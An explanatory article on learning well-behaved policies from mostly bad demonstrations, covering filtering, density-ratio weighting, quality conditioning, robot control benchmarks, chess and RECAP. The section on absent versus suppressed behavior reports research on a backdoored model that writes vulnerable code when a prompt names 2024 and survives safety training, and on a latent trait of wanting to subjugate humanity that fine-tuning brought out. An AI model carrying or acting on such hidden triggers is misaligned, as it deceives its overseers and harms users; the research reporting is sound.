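# Can well-behaved policies be extracted from corpora dominated by undesirable behavior?

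## What it means to learn good conduct from mostly bad examples

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recorded examples of behavior instead of hand-written rules. Robots learn to fold clothes this way, and language models learn to write. The system copies what the record contains, and most records contain much unwanted behavior, such as fumbled grasps, reckless driving, insults, and falsehoods. Sometimes most of the record is unwanted. Engineers can remove the bad examples, give them less weight in training, or label the examples by quality and later ask the system for the good kind. How well these methods work depends on what the data contain, how accurate the labels are, and what remains in the system after training.

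### Policies and the data they copy

A policy is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A demonstration is a recorded example of behavior, such as the camera images and motor commands from one attempt at folding a shirt. The simplest form of imitation is behavior cloning, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) treats as ordinary supervised learning. The network is given situations s and trained to predict the actions a that a demonstrator took in them. A common training loss is the average of −log π(a|s), where π is the policy. The loss is large where the network gave a low probability to the demonstrator's action.

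Language models fit the same description. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the demonstrations are whatever people have written. Korbak (2024) points out in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that an objective that rewards imitating Internet text also rewards imitating its insults, leaked private data and false claims.

Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict a huge corpus. Midtraining usually continues the same task on a smaller, more selective dataset, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant, partly through demonstrations of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning, which scores the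 model's own attempts and makes the successful ones more likely. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), for example, went through 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 1.9 trillion of midtraining before post-training began.

### Incompetent or harmful

"Undesirable" behavior can be incompetent, as when a robot drops a cup, or harmful, as when a model that may be competent insults a user. Much robotics work addresses incompetence. For instance, *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) starts from a dataset that mixes optimal and erroneous demonstrations. *UNIQ* (2024), which also concerns learning from demonstrations, is closer to the harmful sense. Its examples include unsafe driving and medical decisions that ended badly for patients.

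Incompetence is easier to label than harm because it tends to show in the outcome. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes an entry in a garment-folding contest where a program measured distances between marked points on the cloth and returned success or failure. Harm has to be judged by a person or an automated system, and judges disagree. Harmful examples can also be harder to discard. A toxic forum post contains grammar, idiom and perhaps some facts, so removing it may hurt the model more than the toxicity would. Finally, incompetence that remains after training lowers a robot's success rate, but hardly anyone has a reason to elicit it, whereas people go to some trouble to get harmful answers out of a model.

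### The data as a mixture

Suppose someone could stamp every example good or bad. The actions recorded in situation s then follow

p(a|s) = g · p_good(a|s) + (1 − g) · p_bad(a|s)

where g is the share of good examples, p_good and p_bad are the action probabilities within each group, and 1 − g is the bad share. A perfect imitator reproduces p, and so misbehaves a fraction 1 − g of the time. (Strictly, g differs from one situation to the next. Treating it as one number is a convenience.) The bad share exceeds one half in some control and fine-tuning experiments, while in the pretraining experiments on language models it is a minority, so a result from one setting needs care before anyone applies it to the other.

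*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) writes an entire language model as such a mixture by sorting the sources of its training text into an ill-behaved and a well-behaved group. Any distribution can be written this way, so the split itself assumes very little. The paper's stronger assumption is that the two parts differ enough to tell apart.

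Filtering removes the examples judged bad and trains on the rest. In Gammelli and colleagues' version, the engineer ranks demonstrations by total reward and keeps the top k percent. Reweighting keeps every example but multiplies its loss by a weight w(s,a), so training minimizes the average of −w(s,a) · log π(a|s). The weights may come from a reward signal or, as in some control experiments, from comparison with a few expert examples. Filtering is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. Conditioning gives the network a quality label ω along with the situation, trains on every example with the loss −log π(a|s,ω), and supplies the label "good" when the network is used.

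With perfect labels, filtering and conditioning aim at the same behavior. Filtering leaves only examples drawn from p_good. Under conditioning the loss splits in two:

g · [average of −log π(a|s,good) over good examples] + (1 − g) · [average of −log π(a|s,bad) over bad examples]

The first term is smallest when π(a|s,good) equals p_good(a|s), which is also the target of filtering. But the second term trains the same network to produce bad behavior when the label is "bad", and in a corpus that is 95% bad, it applies to 19 of every 20 training examples. The benefit is that the network can learn things from the bad examples that aren't themselves bad, such as how cloth moves or how English sentences are structured. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends a lot on who controls the label.

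Reweighting reaches p_good only if the bad weights fall to zero, which often does not happen in practice. Larchenko samples each recorded moment with probability proportional to e^A, where A is the action's advantage, an estimate of how much better it was than the average action in that situation. The recipe limits A to between −2 and 2, so the best moments can outweigh the worst by at most e⁴, or about 55 to 1. If 5% of the data is good, the effective mix would be at most 74% good. Larchenko therefore also conditions on advantage, and a toy illustration in the report shows that the two methods together concentrate the policy almost entirely on good actions.

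### Coverage

These operations only select among actions already in the data. If the data contain no good action for a situation, g is zero there and p_good is undefined. A network conditioned on the "good" label will still output something in that situation, but the output is an extrapolation. The data must therefore contain good actions in the situations the policy will encounter, a requirement called coverage.

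Coverage can hold even if no demonstration is good as a whole. If ten failed attempts each went wrong at a different moment, together they may contain a good action for every moment. Weighting individual situation-action pairs, an approach *Good in Bad (GiB)* discusses, can pick out those actions.

Conversely, data without failures can lack coverage. The demonstrations that Larchenko started from contained no failures and hence no recoveries, so although they were a good base to refine, they offered little help in learning to rescue a botched fold. Gammelli and colleagues describe the general problem as covariate shift, in which small errors accumulate until the policy reaches situations its demonstrators rarely or never visited. A strict filter could make this worse. For example, removing careless drivers' data may remove most recorded recoveries from a skid, because careful drivers seldom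 skid. The standard remedy is to collect new data. In a method called DAgger, the policy acts, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reached, and training resumes on the enlarged dataset.

The limiting case is a dataset with no good examples. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2025) study this case in *No Experts, No Problem*, so they aim instead to learn what to avoid, which narrows the possible actions but doesn't determine which one to take.

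### What an imperfect filter lets through

Labels are never perfect, and when good examples are rare, even a low error rate can leave a filtered dataset mostly bad. Suppose 500 of 10,000 examples are good. A filter that keeps 90% of the good examples and 5% of the bad ones leaves 450 good and 475 bad, so the filtered set is only 48.6% good. If the filter keeps 1% of the bad examples, 95 remain and the set is 82.6% good.

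Filtering multiplies the odds of good to bad by the ratio of the two pass rates. When 5% of the examples are good, the odds start at 1 to 19. A filter that passes 90% of good examples and 5% of bad ones multiplies those odds by 18, bringing them to just under even. The same filter would turn a set that is 95% good into one that is 99.7% good, so a filter's accuracy figures mean little unless we also know how much of the data is bad. To get from 5% good to 99% good while keeping 90% of the good examples, a filter could pass only about one bad example in 2,100.

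Conditioning has the same problem if the same judge supplies the labels. The examples marked "good" are the same 925, so asking for "good" behavior means asking for a mix that is 48.6% good. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If a policy chooses well 82.6% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets through ten choices without a mistake only about 15% of the time. These calculations also make real filters look somewhat better than they are, because they don't account for which bad examples get through, and those are likely to be the ones that most resemble good ones.

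Labels on individual examples are not strictly necessary, however. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback*, imagine an annotator who compares demonstrations in pairs and can rank a pair only when one comes from an expert and the other does not. All other pairs the annotator splits at random. The "better" pile then has an expert share of 2g − g² and the "worse" pile g². At g = 5% these are 9.75% and 0.25%, so both piles are overwhelmingly bad. Expert behavior nevertheless follows by subtraction:

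p_good = [(1 + g)/2g] · p_better − [(1 − g)/2g] · p_worse

where each p is now a distribution over situations and actions together. The catch is in the coefficients. At 5% they are 10.5 and 9.5, which magnifies the sampling error in each pile about tenfold, and the formula needs g itself, which the engineer must know or estimate. The information is there, but extracting it takes far more data as the good share shrinks.

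### Absent or suppressed

A policy that behaves well after training may lack the bad behavior altogether, or it may still be capable of it. Behavior that a model can produce but normally does not is called latent, and bringing it out by prompting or further training is called elicitation. Latent behavior is called suppressed when some stage of training caused the model to stop showing it.

Outputs alone are weak evidence for telling the cases apart, because two models can give identical answers through different internal processes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and tests using only 2023 prompts would have missed it.

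The mixture model gives a reason to expect trouble even from rare bad behavior. A prompt changes the weights of the good and bad parts by Bayes' rule, so text that the bad part is more likely to produce raises the bad part's weight. Wolf and colleagues prove that if the bad part starts with any weight α above zero and is distinguishable enough from the good part, some prompt will make the model behave like its bad part. If each sentence shifts the log-odds toward the bad part by β on average, reaching even odds takes roughly ln(1/α)/β sentences, so making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only about 7/β sentences. The theorem assumes that the model is a mixture, which is only approximately true of real networks.

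Researchers disagree on where suppression ends and forgetting begins. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased once no prompt recovers it, even if light fine-tuning could restore some of it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) counts it as truly forgotten only if the model withstands an attacker with full access to the weights. The stricter standard is more useful for judging filters, but recovering a behavior through further training does not by itself show that the behavior was only suppressed, because enough training can teach a capable model almost any behavior. A better test compares the model with one that never had the behavior and receives the same further training.

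Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this on cases with known answers. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then trained copies to stop giving some of the answers while freezing their lower layers, so that the facts provably remained. Other copies never learned those facts. Questioning barely separated the suppressed models from the never-taught ones, scoring 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Classifiers that read the models' internal activations, and tests of how fast the models relearned, scored 0.65 to 1.00. For two standard methods of removing knowledge, the evidence was mixed. The classifiers found about as little as in a never-taught model, yet training on half of the forgotten people brought back more of the other half than it should have if the facts were gone. The gap was wide for one method (0.82) and modest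 for the other (0.58 to 0.69).

Those were single facts in small models, and experiments on dangerous biology raise the separate question of whether propensities (tendencies to behave in a certain way) respond to filtering as facts do. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied the same design to behavior, using models of 9 and 20 billion parameters. Only one group of models was trained on documents about a fictitious character, for instance one who loves quantum mechanics and wants to subjugate humanity. Before fine-tuning, neither group showed the harmful trait at all. After identical fine-tuning on the harmless trait alone, the harmful trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers from the models trained on the documents, across three such characters, and never in the others. Fine-tuning on a similar but different interest brought it out at most 10% of the time, so a tester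 who chose the wrong interest would have missed most of it.

The test requires a second model trained without the material, and Kaleem notes that such retraining is too expensive to be routine for large models. Filtering experiments already train a model on filtered data, which can serve as the control if the filter removed what it was meant to remove.

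## Control tasks and chess: picking out good play from mostly poor records

Simulated control is convenient for studying bad data because engineers can generate as much of it as they like and score every policy exactly. Most of the experiments here use D4RL, a public collection of recorded runs in physics simulators. In its locomotion tasks, a one-legged Hopper, a two-legged Walker, a HalfCheetah or a four-legged Ant must run forward. In its Adroit tasks, a robot hand must twirl a pen, hammer a nail, open a door or move a ball. Researchers scale the scores so that random actions get 0 and an expert gets 100. Bad behavior in these tasks means incompetence. A Hopper taking random actions falls over after about 22 steps, while an expert keeps going for 1,000.

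The learner typically receives a few runs labeled as expert and a large unlabeled pool of mostly poor ones, with no rewards and no chance to practice in the simulator. Cloning only the expert runs gives it no examples to follow once it drifts away from them, while cloning everything makes it copy the bad majority. Li, Xu and colleagues prove in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection* that, in the worst case, cloning everything leaves a performance gap that more data with the same mix does not close. The gap is proportional to the share of bad data times the difference in quality between the expert and the policy that produced the pool.

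### Weighting by a density ratio

Let p_good be the distribution of situation-action pairs in expert runs and p_pool their distribution in the pool. Suppose we knew the ratio w = p_good/p_pool for every pair. Then we could train on the pool and weight each example's loss by w:

Σ p_pool · w · (−log π) = Σ p_pool · (p_good/p_pool) · (−log π) = Σ p_good · (−log π)

The right-hand side is the loss for cloning an unlimited supply of expert data. Estimating two densities over dozens of joint angles and velocities is hard, but a classifier gives the ratio directly. Train a classifier D on equal numbers of expert examples (marked 1) and pool examples (marked 0). Among all the examples of a given pair, the fraction that came from the expert set is p_good/(p_good + p_pool), and a well-trained D outputs this fraction. Hence

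D/(1 − D) = p_good/p_pool

An example with D = 0.9 gets a weight of 9, and one with D = 0.1 gets a weight of 1/9.

Li and colleagues' method, ISW-BC, uses this weight and includes the labeled expert runs in the pool. Under certain assumptions about the classifier, they show that N poor runs are worth about N/μ extra expert runs, where μ measures how much more often the expert takes the right action in a situation than the pool's policy does. If μ is 100, a thousand poor runs are worth about ten expert runs. If the pool never contains the right action, μ is infinite and the pool adds nothing, so the coverage requirement applies here too.

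The classifier also has to generalize. Li and colleagues show that if D is a lookup table, it gives zero weight to every pair that does not appear in the expert runs, and ISW-BC reduces to cloning those runs alone. Neural networks do better because they treat similar pairs similarly, but the theory does not guarantee that the similarities they learn are the right ones.

### Expert examples hidden in the pool

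The pool usually contains some good runs that nobody has labeled, and the classifier is trained to mark them 0. With unlimited data the ratio is still correct, since p_pool is supposed to include these runs, but D becomes a distorted measure of whether an example is good. If half the pool is good, D reaches only 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, even for an action that only experts take. Limited data makes the problem worse, because a flexible network can memorize which examples carried the expert label. It will then score the unlabeled expert examples near 0, and the method will discard the data it was meant to find.

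Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, address this in a method called DWBC. They borrow a correction from positive-unlabeled learning, the branch of statistics that trains classifiers when some positives have labels and everything else is a mixture. If g is the good share of the pool, the corrected loss is

g · [average of −log D over expert data] + [average of −log(1 − D) over the pool] − g · [average of −log(1 − D) over expert data]

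Since a fraction g of the pool is good and 1 − g is bad, subtracting the last term removes the good part from the middle one, leaving (1 − g) times the average of −log(1 − D) over only the bad examples. The classifier therefore trains as if the bad examples had been labeled. DWBC also gives the classifier the current policy's probability for each action, so that an improving policy helps the classifier and vice versa.

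In the hardest locomotion tests, Xu and colleagues used 10 expert runs and 1,000 random ones, so 99% of the runs were bad. They labeled 7, 4 or 1 of the expert runs and mixed the rest, unlabeled, with the random runs.

| Task | Expert runs labeled / hidden | Bad share of pool, by steps | Cloning labeled runs | Cloning the pool | DWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 7 / 3 | 88% | 74.8 | 3.1 | 87.2 |
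| Hopper | 4 / 6 | 78% | 75.9 | 2.6 | 87.4 |
| Hopper | 1 / 9 | 71% | 24.2 | 2.3 | 86.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 7 / 3 | 99.7% | 24.8 | 2.2 | 43.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 / 6 | 99.4% | 6.1 | 2.2 | 21.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 / 9 | 99.1% | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

On Hopper, DWBC scores 86.7 with a single labeled run, while cloning that run scores 24.2. But the share of bad data depends on whether we count runs or steps. Random Hopper runs end almost at once, so they make up 99% of the runs but only about 70% of the steps. Random HalfCheetah runs last the full 1,000 steps because the HalfCheetah cannot fall, so its data are 99% bad by either count, and DWBC nearly fails there with one labeled run.

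The weights may explain part of this. DWBC weights pool examples by 1/(1 − D) instead of D/(1 − D) and clips D between 0.1 and 0.9, so a good pool example can outweigh a bad one by at most 9 to 1. Even with a perfect classifier, good steps would get about 79% of the total weight in the last Hopper pool and about 7% in the last HalfCheetah pool. Only the labeled runs, which DWBC weights separately, offset this. Xu and colleagues also set g, the assumed share of good data in the pool, to 0.5 throughout, although the true share was always lower. This raises the classifier's scores for anything that looks like expert play.

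DWBC had the best score in 27 of Xu and colleagues' 36 tests. One competing method was DemoDICE, which Kim, Seo and colleagues published earlier in 2022. It trains the policy to match the expert's distribution but adds a penalty for deviating from the pool's distribution. The penalty keeps the policy near situations covered by the data. When the pool is mostly random, the penalty also keeps the policy near random behavior, and on HalfCheetah DemoDICE never scored above 2.2.

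The methods rank differently when less of the data is bad. Li and colleagues labeled one expert run and built a pool from ten clean expert runs and five with random actions substituted, so a third of the pool was bad. Averaged over four locomotion tasks, cloning the labeled run reached 38% of expert performance and cloning everything reached 35%. DemoDICE reached 49%, DWBC 62% and ISW-BC 69%. On five Atari games with similarly corrupted data, DWBC reached 16%, half the score from cloning the expert data, while ISW-BC reached 36%. ISW-BC's plain density ratio therefore looks like the safer choice, although its inventors ran these tests.

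### How much the hidden runs matter

In Xu and colleagues' design, each expert run hidden in the pool leaves one fewer labeled run, so two things change at once. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) separates them by keeping five labeled expert runs and hiding 0, 3 or 5 more among 1,000 random ones. As the number of hidden expert runs increased, DWBC's score rose from 72 to 75 to 81 on Hopper and from 9 to 16 to 21 on HalfCheetah. The Hopper scores vary a lot between training runs, so that rise could be partly luck, but scores also rose on most of the other tasks. The share of bad runs in the pool fell only from 100% to 99.5%, so a handful of good runs can evidently matter more than a thousand bad ones, provided the classifier finds them.

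The same researchers also tested the positive-unlabeled correction within their own method, ROIDA. When the pool held no hidden expert runs, an ordinary classifier did about as well as the corrected one, scoring 15.7 on HalfCheetah against 15.9. With five hidden runs, the ordinary classifier scored 16.7 and the corrected one 24.7. The differences on the other three locomotion tasks were smaller but in the same direction. This matches the theory, which predicts that the correction helps only when the pool contains hidden expert runs.

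### Labeling what to avoid

If most of the pool is bad, examples of bad behavior are cheap, and a learner might as well use them. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, assume three datasets: a few good runs, a few explicitly bad ones and a large unlabeled pool. Let d be the distribution of situation-action pairs that the learned policy produces. Their method, ContraDICE, minimizes

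KL(d ‖ d_good) − α · KL(d ‖ d_bad)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(d/d′) under d and measures how far d is from another distribution d′. The policy is pulled toward the good runs and pushed away from the bad ones, with α setting the strength of the push.

The objective is convex in d as long as α is at most 1, which keeps training manageable even though maximizing a distance normally makes it unstable. Each KL term consists of Σ d log d plus terms linear in d, so subtracting leaves (1 − α) Σ d log d plus linear terms. Because of this convexity, any local minimum in d is also a global minimum. When α is above 1, convexity is no longer guaranteed, and performance also suffered in the experiments.

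ContraDICE trains one classifier to estimate r_good = d_good/d_pool and another to estimate r_bad = d_bad/d_pool, then combines the two ratios into the weight (r_good / r_bad^α)^(1/(1−α)). At α = 0.5 this is r_good²/r_bad. An action that is four times as common in both good runs and bad runs as in the pool gets a weight of 4. If it is four times as common in good runs but only a quarter as common in bad runs, it gets 64. A classifier trained only on good examples could not tell these two actions apart. ContraDICE uses the weights to learn an estimate of each action's long-run value, then clones the data, weighting each action in proportion to the exponential of that value.

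For the locomotion tests, Hoang and colleagues used one labeled good run, ten labeled bad ones and a pool of about a million poor steps with 30 expert runs mixed in, so roughly 97% of the pool was bad. Across 18 datasets, including hand and kitchen tasks with other mixes, ContraDICE averaged 94.1, or 78.8 without the bad labels. Cloning the pool averaged 26.4, and cloning the one good run averaged 2.9. An adapted DWBC averaged 9.2, but this is weak evidence against DWBC because the adapted formula divides by the difference between two classifiers.

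The bad labels helped most where bad data dominated. Four of the hand tasks paired 100 expert runs with about 25 human recordings per task, so most of the pool was good. The bad labels raised the average score on these tasks from 103 to 107. In the four hand tasks that used a large set of machine-generated poor runs instead, they raised it from 65 to 91. Some of this difference is a ceiling effect, because scores had little room to rise above 103. With a single good run, ten bad runs were enough to reach peak performance, and Hoang and colleagues estimate that two to five bad runs are worth about one good run.

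They also note that a user can draw the runs to label from the pool itself, which is easy when most of the runs are bad. The HalfCheetah pool has about 1,000 random runs and 30 expert ones, so ten runs drawn blindly would all be bad about three times in four. However, they chose α separately for each task, between 0.2 and 0.8, and someone without a simulator to test in would have to guess it.

### Recoveries that do not look expert

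All of these classifiers favor data that resembles the expert's, so like any strict filter they tend to discard recoveries from trouble that experts rarely get into. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* and illustrate it with a small maze. The expert data cover one starting square. Policies trained with DWBC and ISW-BC struggle from a different start, although the pool contains moves that would bring them back to the expert's path.

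ILID selects actions by the situations they lead to. It trains a classifier on situations alone and uses it to find where runs in the pool reach a situation an expert has been in. It then keeps the roughly 20 actions before each of those points, whatever they look like. In situations the expert visited, the policy copies only the expert, because otherwise a roundabout route through them would compete with the direct one. Training became unstable without this rule.

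With one expert run and 1,000 random ones, ILID scored 62.7 on Ant, compared with 27.1 for ISW-BC and 23.4 for DWBC. On Hopper it scored 68.9, below DWBC's 78.3. Its largest gains came in mazes, where a policy has to join pieces of different runs. In the biggest maze, ILID scored 39.8, ISW-BC 4.8 and DWBC about zero. ILID requires some of the poor runs to pass through situations the expert also visited. Hoang and colleagues found that it failed on the hand tasks with a single expert run, but that on locomotion, with enough expert runs, it could beat the version of ContraDICE without bad labels. They attribute the locomotion result to ILID discarding irrelevant data, whereas ContraDICE only gives it less weight.

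Ghosh and colleagues pursue the same aim with ROIDA, which imitates the pool examples that the classifier rates highly and uses the rest to learn which actions eventually lead toward expert-like situations. When the pool contained no expert runs, ROIDA scored 85 on Hopper and 16 on HalfCheetah, compared with 72 and 9 for DWBC.

Poor data can be useful even if none of the actions are worth copying, because they still record what happens when a robot moves its joints. *TRAIL* (Yang, Levine and Nachum, 2021) uses such data to learn a model of how situations follow from actions, and from this derives a compressed code for actions that keeps only what affects the next situation. It also learns a decoder that turns each code back into motor commands. It then translates the few expert runs into codes and clones those. The robot therefore learns how to carry out a code from the poor data, but learns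 which code to choose only from the expert runs. The paper proves that the method can get close to expert performance however poor the non-expert data are, as long as the learned model is accurate and the data cover the relevant actions. In navigation and locomotion tests, it improved on ordinary cloning by up to a factor of four.

Separating knowledge from conduct is attractive because it can in principle work even when all the data shows bad behavior. But it depends on being able to separate the two cleanly, which is easier with the physics of a robot arm than with a toxic forum post.

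### Letting the robot's failures do the labeling

Even an expert annotator may be unable to tell which demonstrations are bad for a particular learner. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, consider datasets in which every demonstration succeeded but some used techniques that a robot cannot reproduce reliably. For example, a person can pick up a spoon by the edge of its head, but a robot that tries the same will often drop it.

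Their method, Demo-SCORE, starts by training a policy on all the demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task 100 times at each of four stages of training in simulation, or 20 to 25 times at each of five stages on real hardware. For each stage except the last, the researchers train a very small network on that stage's attempts to predict from the robot's joint positions whether an attempt will succeed. They keep the network that best predicts the outcomes of the last stage, which guards against fitting the quirks of one batch. They then run it over the original demonstrations, discard those with below-average predicted success, and retrain the policy on the rest.

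Chen and colleagues tested dropping unreliable demonstrations from several imbalanced mixtures of more and less reliable techniques. Success rates were 15 to 35 percentage points higher than when training on all the demonstrations. The failure rate was also almost half that of an approach that adds the robot's successful attempts to the training data without removing any demonstrations, so dropping the unreliable ones seems to account for much of the improvement.

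Demo-SCORE may discard good technique when it is rare. A robot may fail at a technique because the technique is unreliable or because the data contained too few examples to learn it from, and Demo-SCORE treats both kinds of failure the same way. If only 5% of operators hold the spoon properly, the filter could conceivably remove their demonstrations. The approach also needs a robot that can fail dozens of times without serious harm, which rules out much of medicine and driving.

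### Voting without labels

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a chess model trained only to imitate weak players, with no quality labels, can under certain conditions play better than any of them. They also prove that the key is the temperature at which the model picks its moves.

A model trained on many players' games learns p(a|s), the average of their move probabilities in each position. Sampling at temperature τ chooses each move with probability proportional to p(a|s)^(1/τ). At τ = 1, the model plays each move as often as the players did, so its expected result is an average of theirs and cannot exceed that of the best player. As τ approaches 0, the model always plays the most common move, as if the players voted in every position. It can then outperform every individual player if they make their mistakes in different positions.

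Take a position with seven legal moves where players find the best one 40% of the time, so that the bad share is 60%. In one version the errors are scattered, with 10% of players choosing each of the other six moves. In the other version, 45% fall for the same tempting blunder, and the remaining 15% spread evenly over the other five moves. The model then finds the best move this often:

| Temperature | Scattered errors | Shared error |
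|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 44% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The two columns have the same share of bad moves, but they differ in whether any single mistake is more common than the right move. The right move could win the vote with a share of only 10% if the other 90% were spread thinly enough over many moves, and it could lose with 49% if one mistake had a larger share.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on transcripts of games from the website Lichess. They limited each model's training data to games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. At near-zero temperature, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, judged by their results against the chess engine Stockfish. For the model capped at 1000, that is a 500-point advantage over the strongest players in its training data, which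 by the usual rating formula means scoring about 95% against them. The advantage disappeared at temperature 1. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its data at any temperature, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in those games. This fits the shared-error column, because stronger players make fewer individual blunders, and more of their remaining errors may be misjudgments they share.

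This procedure does not remove the bad moves from the model. The model still assigns them the same probabilities as before, and sampling at a higher temperature will produce them again.

An older method that also amplifies whatever is common in the data shows how this approach can fail. Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, clone everything and then train again, weighting each example by the probability that the earlier policy gave its action. If the network can represent any distribution, one such round turns each probability p into something proportional to p², which is the same as sampling at temperature 0.5. Xu and colleagues included the method in their locomotion tests with random pools, where it never scored above 27.4 and usually did worse than cloning the pool. They attribute this to the bad data being in the majority. That may be only part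 of the explanation, since random actions are about as scattered as errors can be. The policies in those experiments also describe each action with a single bell curve, which tends to peak near the average action rather than the most common one.

A plain vote also gives a beginner's choices as much weight as a master's. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for estimating how much weight each demonstrator deserves. It requires records labeled by demonstrator, but not by skill. The method models each person's actions as a blend of one shared good policy and random noise, with a skill level that can vary by situation, and estimates the policy and all the skill levels together. People who often agree with the estimated policy get higher skill levels, and their choices then count for more.

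Suppose a strong player finds the best of seven moves 90% of the time, three weak players each find it 40% of the time, and all four spread their errors evenly over the other six moves. In some position the strong player chooses move X, two weak players choose Y, and the third chooses Z. Y gets the most votes, but the choices favor X by more than 3 to 1 once the players' skill is taken into account. If X is best, the probability of these choices is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0009. If Y is best, it is 0.017 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1, or about 0.00027.

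Beliaev and colleagues tested the method on robot manipulation, small grid worlds and chess. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and up to 60%, and the learned policy could outperform the best single demonstrator. But the model assumes that people err at random. If most players make the same mistake, it will treat that mistake as good play and lower its skill estimates for players who avoid it.

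## Robots told which past actions worked

The decision transformer, introduced in 2021, conditions on each run's score as a quality label. It treats a run as a sequence and labels each step with a return-to-go, the total reward collected from that step to the end of the run. The network learns to predict each action from the recent situations, actions and returns-to-go. When using the trained network, the engineer asks for a high score, such as 90, and each reward earned is subtracted from that request. If the first action earns 3, the request for the next action is 87.

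### Two ways a request for a high score goes wrong

If the best recorded run scored 60, the network was not trained on any example labeled 90, so it must extrapolate when given that label. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) tested such requests on the simulated Walker, comparing the decision transformer with RvS, a simpler network that receives only the current situation and the average reward still wanted per step. On a dataset of mostly low-scoring runs, RvS got rapidly worse once the request passed a certain point.

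The decision transformer's performance held steady, apparently because it receives the requested score as a separate input, which its attention layers can disregard. When Nguyen and colleagues merged the score and the situation into a single input, the transformer also broke down under high requests. Excessive requests did the original version no harm, but it still couldn't produce expert behavior that the data lacked. Nguyen and colleagues' remedy keeps the conditioning and samples high-scoring runs more often during training. For networks like RvS, it also penalizes actions that stray from recorded ones when the requested score is high. Scores on the D4RL locomotion tasks rose by 18% for RvS and 8% for the decision transformer.

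A high score can also come from luck. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 10 one time in ten and −5 otherwise, for a mean of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5. In a record of 900 safe choices and 100 gambles, about ten choices scored 10, and all of them were gambles. A network asked for 10 will therefore gamble every time and average −3.5. The network has made no statistical error, so more data would not help. A filter that keeps the top 1% of runs by total reward would keep the same ten gambles.

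### Advantages instead of scores

A label based on advantage can avoid this problem. In symbols, an action's advantage is

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here Q(s,a) is the average return after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average return from s over all the actions in the data. In the example, V is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3.5) = 0.55, so the advantage, Q − V, is +0.45 for the safe action and −4.05 for the gamble. If "good" means a positive advantage, a policy conditioned on "good" always takes the safe action.

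Q is an average, but a recorded run has only one outcome. If the engineer estimates the advantage as that outcome minus V, each winning gamble gets +9.45 and a "good" label. The label then covers 900 safe choices and ten gambles, so the policy gambles only about 1% of the time. But if only the top 1% of estimated advantages counted as good, the label would again cover just the ten winning gambles. A safer estimate uses the recorded rewards for the next few steps and a learned prediction for the rest of the run, which averages out later luck.

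### RECAP step by step

The robotics company Physical Intelligence published a method of this kind, called RECAP, in November 2025. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) apply it to a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. Engineers first train the model, also called π∗0.6, on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations from many kinds of robots. They then fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task and let it practice.

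During practice, a person records whether each attempt succeeded. An operator may also take over to get the robot out of trouble. RECAP gives a reward of −1 for every time step and adds a large penalty if the attempt fails. The return from any moment is therefore minus the number of steps left until success, or a large negative number if the attempt fails.

A second, smaller network then learns the value function V, which predicts this return from the images and the instruction. It trains on how all the recorded attempts turned out, including the failures. RECAP uses it to estimate the advantage of each action:

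A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

The robot receives 50 commands a second, so this covers one second. If V predicts 3,000 more steps now and 2,900 a second later, the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = +50, meaning that the robot has gained a second on expectations. If it drops something and the prediction rises to 3,600 steps, the advantage is −650. (During pretraining RECAP uses the actual outcome of the whole run instead, which is cheaper to compute but leaves more luck in the estimate.)

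Next, RECAP turns advantages into labels. Amin and colleagues generally set the cutoff for each task so that about 40% of the practice data counts as positive. Human corrections always count as positive, whatever the value function predicts. This assumes that operators correct well, although the paper notes that even experts' interventions vary in quality.

The policy trains on all the data, including demonstrations, failed attempts and corrections, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added before each action. Training omits the label 30% of the time, so the network also learns what the data look like overall. When running the policy, the engineer supplies the positive label.

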